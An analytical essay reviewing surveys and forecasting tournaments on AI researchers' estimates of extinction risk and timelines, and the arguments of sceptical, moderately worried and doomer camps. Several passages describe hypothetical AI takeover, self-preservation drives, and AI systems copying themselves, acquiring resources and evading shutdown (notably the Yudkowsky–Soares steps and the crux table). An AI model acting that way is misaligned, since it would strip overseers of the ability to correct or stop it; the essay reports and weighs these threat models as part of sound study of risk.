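Another survey question gives some further evidence that opinion moved in the same direction. AI Impacts asks what global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But in December 2024, as many respondents wanted a faster pace as wanted a slower one (34% each).

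The most likely explanation is that concern rose a little between 2023 and 2024. Some of the apparently sudden change in 2024 may also have been under way for years, because a median can stay flat while opinions shift. If the share of people giving at least 10% grew slowly from 2016 onwards, the median would have stayed at 5% until that share passed one half.

### Timelines moved much further

In 2016, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. By December 2024, that had fallen to 18 years. Eight years of this 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to researchers forecasting an earlier date.

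Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The date had moved by only two years in the previous six, from 2061 to 2059, and then jumped to 2047. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 wave, puts the jump at 13 years, which implies a starting date of 2060.) AI Impacts widened its sample from two venues to six for the 2023 wave, which could have caused some of the jump, but respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to everyone else. The date came forward by another five years in the following 14 months.

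The direction of change in these forecasts is more certain than the year. When AI Impacts asks about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date is decades later than the headline forecast, which leaves those answers out. Grace called this omission a bias when she reported the 2022 results. The later date has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. Forecasts under both wordings have moved much earlier, though they are half a century apart.

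Timelines shortened by 12 years between 2022 and 2023, but the medians on all three of the repeated risk questions did not change. This is what we should expect from people who already thought that very capable AI would arrive eventually. The general question has no deadline, so a researcher who moves the arrival of such AI from 2059 to 2047 has no need to change her estimate of whether it will ever cause a catastrophe. She has little reason to change her answer to the 100-year version either, because both dates fall well within that period.

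Shorter timelines could still have raised the risk by leaving less time for alignment work. The five-outcome question should detect this because it measures conditional risk, but its median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The survey can't show whether most researchers think the lost time matters little, whether they think it matters but something else reassured them, or whether the rise was too small to move the median to the next round number.

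More AI researchers are seriously concerned about the spread of false information than about takeover by a misaligned AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

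### Asking the same people again

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 machine-learning researchers, and 524 replied. Some had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Others had taken part in the 2016 survey, which makes the study unusual, because a change in who was surveyed can't explain why the same person gives a different answer.

AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues also reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. If a researcher answered 2060 in 2016 and 2045 in 2019, she may have changed her mind, or she may have thought the second definition described an easier target. Such changes can make a large difference. In the AI Impacts survey, two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 56 years apart in December 2024.

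The study also covers only three years, all before the big change in timelines. To find out how individuals' views changed between 2022 and 2023, someone would have to repeat it for those years with identical questions. AI Impacts may already have some of the data, since Grace presumes that some people remember taking the survey in an earlier year. If AI Impacts could link their answers, it would have a small panel.

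### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a veteran machine-learning researcher, thinks the survey is written from a doomer's point of view. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

He has a point about the five-outcome question, where respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. A researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build it can't express this in her answer. The general question doesn't have that problem, yet its mean was higher in 2023. It could still influence people more subtly, because asking about the probability of extinction suggests that the probability is worth discussing.

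AI Impacts replies that extinction isn't the focus of the survey. Half of the respondents answer questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The order is random, so comparing the two halves' extinction estimates would directly test one part of Dietterich's complaint.

A related worry is that people who say 5% mean something tiny, since lay people give far lower estimates once they have seen the odds of other rare events. Grace thinks this is unlikely to affect the median much. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1. Also, the people who had thought most about the social effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to other people's or somewhat higher. If thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates, this group should have given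 the lowest ones.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. People who already find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their higher estimates don't show how further thought would change everyone else's. The argument about whole numbers is better, though it works less well for someone who rounds a real estimate of 2% or 3% up to 5%.

Grace also concedes that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that nobody knows how much of each person's estimate refers to each outcome. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction when they had the chance. The answers therefore don't support headlines that report the median as "a 10% chance of extinction".

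### Who replies and who stays away

Critics also point to the low response rate. Grace cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but suggested that about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The AI Impacts survey's response rate is reasonably good by that standard. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which reached a similar population, had a response rate of 4%.

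A normal response rate can still hide a bias if worried researchers are keener to take part. AI Impacts looked for signs of this in the 2023 answers:

- About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% said that they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI safety researchers would almost all say this, so they can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.
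- Among people who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median risk was 5%, the same as for everyone.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher risk estimates. Their absence would have made the results less alarming.

The third check is the most convincing. People who have barely thought about the dangers of AI are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of them, and the median stays the same when only their answers are counted.

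But this can't make up for the absence of researchers who stayed away because they think the whole subject is silly. Grace knows of a few who declined because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two cited objections to what such research might lead to. One objection was that it might help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other was that "long-term" risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems.

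A tiny informal poll suggested that opinions like these might explain about 10% of the non-responses, though Grace thinks the real share is probably lower. We can check how much difference even 10% would make. In 2023, 85% of the people invited didn't reply, so 10% of them would be 8.5% of everyone on the list. Suppose that all of these people would have said 0%, and that the rest of the non-respondents are like the people who answered. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile:

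(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 = 45%

According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as the 2023 median. So even a fairly large boycott by sceptics wouldn't have changed the median.

The 10% median in December 2024 is much more fragile. If only about 15 to 45 of the more worried respondents had ignored the invitation, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. The response rate had also dropped by a third since 2023, and nobody knows whether the drop was the same among worried and unworried researchers. The data also needed more cleaning. AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies it received, after removing people it had invited by mistake. That is a legitimate reason to exclude replies, but it removed 23% of them, and Grace had criticised the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20%.

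The survey is therefore better evidence of how concerned researchers are than of how much their concern has grown recently. A small bias could produce the difference between 5% and 10%, but only a very large one could produce a median of 5% if the true figure were negligible.

### After December 2024

AI Impacts published the fourth wave of its survey nearly two years after respondents answered it. They hadn't seen any of the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026, so their 10% median doesn't reflect how researchers reacted to those developments. No survey of comparable size and design has covered that period.

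The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% ruled it out. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

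This result isn't directly comparable with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, so it doesn't show that support for slowing down has surged. AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, which isn't the same as asking what should happen. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is also about ten points either way, even if the sample is random. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed preprints, while AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in six selective venues.

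The poll's timelines are even harder to compare with those from AI Impacts, because the two surveys asked about different levels of AI. Of the 103 researchers, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The 2042 date from AI Impacts is for high-level machine intelligence, which has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher could think that the first already exists and that the second is 20 years away.

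The poll also includes no p(doom) estimates. Researchers who think there is a 5% chance that self-improving AI will kill everyone might call this a "somewhat plausible" major risk, and so might those who put the chance at 40%. In the poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7%, or ten people, expected it to be extremely bad.

Interviews offer more detail on researchers at the leading AI companies, whom the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though a sample of 25 people who agreed to discuss this particular risk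 can't show how common that view is. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. If that difference holds more widely, a survey that reached more company staff would probably find shorter timelines.

Asking AI models what researchers think would cost less than a new survey, but it can't show whether researchers have changed their minds since the earlier ones. Some studies already use models' answers in place of human ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 models with those of the 1,321 people who got the general extinction question in 2023. The 10% in its title happens to match the median from December 2024. The paper warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, including published expert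 polls. A model trained on reports of the earlier surveys may repeat their results.

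## Who is dismissive, who is moderately worried and who expects catastrophe

Hanania reports that in December 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, while at least a quarter gave 1% or less and at least a quarter gave 25% or more.

Any numerical boundaries between the dismissive, moderately worried and doomer positions are arbitrary, but the positions rest on different kinds of argument. People who disagree only slightly about each step of an argument can still end up in different positions.

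### How many people hold each position

The reported figures for December 2024 don't include the share of respondents who gave more than 50%. But Portfolio reports that 26% gave at least 25%, so doomers can't have made up more than about a quarter of the sample. For a lower limit we have to use the 2023 data, in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. At least one researcher in twenty therefore gave 70% or more that year.

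If that group didn't shrink in the following year, doomers made up between 5% and 26% of the sample. About 10% is a reasonable guess, because many people in the most worried quarter probably chose 25%, 30% or 50%, and an answer of exactly 50% counts as moderately worried.

At least 25% of respondents were dismissive, but fewer than half were, because 51% gave an answer of 10% or more. The moderately worried were therefore probably the largest group, with more than half of the sample.

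People who ask a chatbot will get a false impression of agreement, because the middle 90% of the AI models' answers in the same paper ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%.

### What the scale of the chart does

The December 2024 answers look very different on a linear axis, which gives every percentage point the same space, and on a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same space. This table shows how tightly each quarter of the answers is packed on each axis. The last column assumes that nobody answered below 0.1%.

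| Quarter of respondents | Answers | Share of respondents per percentage point | Share of respondents per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least worried | up to 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 1–10% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Third | 10–25% | 1.7% | 63% |
| Most worried | 25–100% | 0.3% | 42% |

Researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't form three separate peaks on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, most estimates are near zero and the few researchers who expect catastrophe are in the tail, while on a logarithmic scale, estimates are most concentrated between 10% and 25% and the dismissive researchers are in the tail. Quartiles are too coarse to rule out small clusters, but Hanania describes a chart of 2022 estimates as roughly even from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale.

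A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero. The chart in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* puts every estimate from 0% to 0.1% at the bottom edge, which can make people with quite different views look like one group.

Odds are a better guide than percentage points to how hard it would be for people to persuade one another, because evidence multiplies a person's odds. Someone at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10%, and someone at 10% needs a ratio of 9 to reach 50%. So in odds, a researcher at 1% is slightly further from the median of 10% than the median is from 50%, although the gaps are 9 and 40 percentage points. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, so he would need a ratio of more than 1,000 to reach 10%.

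### The case for dismissing the risk

LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive eventually, but not from large language models, which he thinks lack a real understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He also argues that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. He says humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it, testing it and fixing what goes wrong.

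His argument about language models is only about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Since he thinks it will arrive, an estimate below 0.01% has to depend almost entirely on his other two arguments, which are about the risk once it exists. He needs to be extremely confident in those two arguments to justify an estimate that low.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, objects that the extinction scenarios are vague. He thinks they amount to saying that extinction could happen, and nobody can prove that it couldn't.

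Other sceptics have looked at the scenarios in more detail. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already online, but such weapons are rare because laws and supply controls work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet.

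*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a disaster that kills billions isn't extinction if some people survive, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone will die, but a much weaker one to the claim that people will permanently lose control, which could happen without anyone dying. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing over more and more power to AI as it automates the economy.

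Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that hospitals, banks and governments will adopt AI slowly however fast laboratories improve it, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to notice problems. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They think a clever system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and can shut it down, so safety doesn't depend on perfect alignment.

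This argument is weakest where adoption is fast. An AI company can give a new model access to its own computers the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't fully fit the dismissive position. They decline to give a probability, and they want governments to prepare for AI accidents and misuse in ways that would help even if they are wrong about superintelligence.

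### The case for worry without expecting doom

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his estimates in a post called *My views on "doom"*:

- 22% for an AI takeover.
- 9% for most people dying for some other reason, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.
- 15% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some other way in that period, for example by creating a permanent dystopia.

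These add up to 46%, the figure *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives for Christiano. More than half of that comes from outcomes other than AI takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, but the difference may not mean much, because he wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

He doesn't give a higher estimate, mostly because he expects people to learn by trial and error. In a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he agreed that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could permanently take control. But he expected people to have weaker systems first and to learn from their smaller misbehaviors. He also expected those systems to help with alignment research before any could take over. So he thinks the problem is solvable but that people may not solve it in time. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control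 "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Others hold a moderate position because they are very uncertain. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a government-backed review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the future course of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". It finds that researchers can't yet explain how these systems reach their decisions and that no technique gives a quantitative guarantee of safety, but also that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. These findings are a reason to avoid putting the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% or 99%, but they don't help anyone choose between 5% and 40%.

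The review also isn't evidence that its contributors hold the moderate position. They said in 2024 that they still disagreed about the risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that backed it.

People who give moderate estimates aren't necessarily relaxed about the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and considers that risk absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. Some well-known moderate estimates also cover more than existential risk. Many lists include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%, but in the interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He included harm caused by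 people and governments as well as by the AI itself.

### The case for expecting catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in several steps that catastrophe is the default outcome:

1. Nothing stops AI from becoming far more capable than humans.
2. Engineers grow neural networks through training and can't read a system's goals from the result, so its real goals will probably differ from the ones they wanted.
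3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and materials, so an AI that doesn't care about people will take what they need to live. It doesn't have to hate anyone.
4. People can't stop an opponent that is much smarter than they are, and after losing once they don't get a second attempt.

Critics say that the fourth step lacks detail. Soares told CNN that an AI might, for example, make its own organisms in an automated laboratory, or wait until robots can build factories that make more robots. But he doesn't think the argument depends on these examples, because he expects a much smarter system to find methods that people haven't imagined. Yudkowsky often compares this to chess, where an amateur playing against the best program can't predict its moves but can still be sure of losing.

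Xing calls this kind of argument handwaving and wants a chain of physical evidence. The chess analogy doesn't fully answer him, because a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, while an AI starts without hands, factories or legal rights. Intelligence clearly helps with getting those things, but how much and how quickly is an open question.

Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most on the second and fourth steps. Both think that training can produce the wrong goals, but Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weak systems will still apply to systems capable enough to take over.

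Yudkowsky doesn't give a percentage, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at above 95%. Others do give numbers, and the same list has Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Because his estimate is conditional, someone who expects governments to act could accept it and still have a low p(doom).

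### How small disagreements produce large ones

Suppose that a catastrophe requires all four of the steps above, and that three people each give the same probability to every step, assuming the earlier ones hold:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all four | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | Dismissive |
| 70% | 24% | Moderately worried |
| 90% | 66% | Doomer |

The second and third people both think every step is likely, but one expects humanity to survive and the other doesn't. This may partly explain why estimates spread so smoothly over several orders of magnitude. When people multiply several uncertain numbers, their answers tend to spread out on a logarithmic scale even if they don't fall into distinct camps.

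Yudkowsky rejects this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if they forget to raise the probabilities of later steps after assuming the earlier ones happen. He has a point, but people can also make doom look almost certain by listing many separate ways for the world to end.

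### Field's two outlooks

Severin Field tried to find out the reasons for researchers' estimates of AI risk. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field took objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers and turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are six of them, with the average rating in each group:

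| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
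| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two and to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other, an outlook he calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

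Field found groups of statements, which doesn't show that researchers fall into separate groups. Height and weight are also correlated, but that doesn't mean there are two kinds of people. In his figures, 43% think that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must think both.

In the table, the three groups nearly agree about whether advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. They disagree much more about whether people could still turn such a system off and whether existing methods can produce one at all, which suggests that these two questions are the cruxes. However, the safety column represents only about ten people.

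### Why familiarity isn't the same as persuasion

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. According to Field's results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but his abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

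People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing safety research rather than from disagreeing with it.

Familiarity with alignment may make some people worried, but this survey can't show that it does. Someone who is already worried has a reason to read about alignment, so worry may cause familiarity. A researcher's job or friends may also cause both. The terms come from literature written by worried people, so a sceptic may know an idea but not its name. In the survey, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most hardly knew the term for this idea.

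The safety researchers could account for most of the pattern by themselves. Across the whole sample, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was only −0.23. The ten safety researchers would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if there were no connection among the other hundred people. This assumes that they rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible on a five-point scale.

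Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning. The link between familiarity with safety research and worry doesn't show that learning about the research causes worry, since the same reasoning would imply that learning about machine learning reduces it. Field tested directly whether reading short passages changes people's views and found no significant effect.

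How much researchers seem to know about AI safety also depends on how broadly the question defines it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average, but the survey described it as making systems more robust, trustworthy and responsive to their operators' intentions. Many engineers routinely do that work without reading anything about extinction.

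### Even safety leaders mostly don't expect doom

Most leaders of the safety field do not seem to hold the doomer position, which suggests that knowing the arguments well is not enough to lead people to it. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

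The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. So at least three-quarters of the respondents did not expect catastrophe, although nine (15%) gave 70% or more. Nobody was dismissive, as might be expected at a summit on existential risk.

Respondents' estimates of the risk from AI alone may be lower still, because the question didn't mention AI. An answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from such effects of new technology. Others put the chance of extinction below 10% and were mainly thinking of disempowerment. But critics of the survey complained that the guest list favoured one part of the safety community, so the survey may have missed some of the most pessimistic people.

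In terms of odds, the typical safety leader's 25% is halfway between the median researcher's 10% and the 50% at which the doomer position begins, with a factor of three on each side. By this measure, the typical safety leader is closer to the typical researcher than that researcher is to a colleague at 1%. The comparison is rough, since AI Impacts asked its question 14 months earlier and set no deadline.

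### The same argument ten years earlier

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much smarter than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and that nobody would be able to stop it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that November in an essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

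Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took the other side. He argued that a system that optimises for some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes, because its objective leaves them out. He saw this, rather than malevolence, as the problem. Except for the timelines, this disagreement is very close to the one in Field's survey.

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about an excerpt from Russell's argument. It also asked how likely it was that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. In such an explosion, AI that can do AI research would improve itself faster and faster. The answers were spread across all five options, which suggests that researchers were not split into two camps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 26% chose "quite unlikely", 24% "unlikely", 21% "about even",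 17% "likely" and 12% "quite likely".

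## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The arguments for and against worrying about AI have changed little in ten years, and neither side has persuaded the other. One possible reason is that people rarely have to answer their opponents at length. The Forecasting Research Institute paid people to do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament offered its 169 participants money for persuasive arguments as well as for good forecasts, but hardly any of them changed their minds.

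### The 2022 tournament

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The tournament had four stages, in which people worked in teams to improve their own forecasts and the written reasons for them.

It is hard to reward accuracy on a question about 2100, because nobody will know the answer for decades. The Institute got round this with reciprocal scoring. Forecasters also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closer they came, the better their score. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction:

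| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000 but not permanent loss of control, so a person's p(doom) could be much higher than their extinction forecast.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. After five months, the median AI expert's estimate of AI risk by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

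Different timelines explain only a little of this disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

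The two groups agreed much more about what to do. The Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster can think extinction is very unlikely and still think too few people are working to prevent it.

### Why so few people moved

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of their own forecast in the meantime. Most of this participant's dozen teammates were anonymous. Another said they had often changed their views in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

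According to a commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Any difference between the experts' median at the start and at the end could therefore be due to who left rather than to people changing their views.

Others thought the debate had the wrong participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions.

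Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), followed up the tournament with a smaller study that tested four explanations:

- People hadn't engaged with the other side enough to understand it.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about something more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

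### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

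The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view.

The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

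| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The same 22 people answered both times, so these changes can't be due to a difference in who responded. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to a kind of AI takeover that the definition of catastrophe excludes. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason.

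The sceptics didn't move in any consistent direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and both groups described the other's case much as its own members did. For example, the concerned participants knew that sceptics find it hard to see how anything could kill everybody, and the sceptics knew that alignment is an unsolved technical problem. This is good evidence that people had listened, but weaker evidence that they had absorbed the arguments, since someone can list the reasons for a view without feeling their force, as Carlsmith did for years.

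The way the organisers chose the sceptics also made persuasion less likely. All of the sceptics had finished the 2022 tournament with forecasts below 1%, so anyone the arguments had pushed above 1% that year was excluded. The study therefore shows that people who stayed sceptical through months of argument can stay sceptical through two more months of it. It is weaker evidence about researchers who have never given the matter much thought.

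### What would change their minds

The second explanation was that the two groups had different expectations for the next few years. If so, their views should converge by 2030. To test this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and forecast the most promising ones. Each person estimated the probability that an event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

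There were 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For every pair and every question, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would be expected to shrink their disagreement, on a logarithmic scale that gives weight to differences between very small probabilities. These are the results for the median pair on seven of the questions, all about events by 2030:

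| Event | Chance, median sceptic | Chance, median concerned | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.4% smaller |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 2.1% smaller |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 2.0% smaller |
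| The computing needed for top results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 15% | 1.4% smaller |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 0.6% smaller |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2.0% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved | 3% | 20% | 10.3% larger |

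Even the best crux would remove only about 5% of the disagreement. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, if the US government required developers to test AI systems, or if AI became a partisan issue, though these are all popular topics.

Some of these questions may have failed because of their wording. People spent only about ten minutes on most of them. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models wouldn't have moved the median person on either side. One concerned participant explained that such a demonstration wouldn't be very hard to produce.

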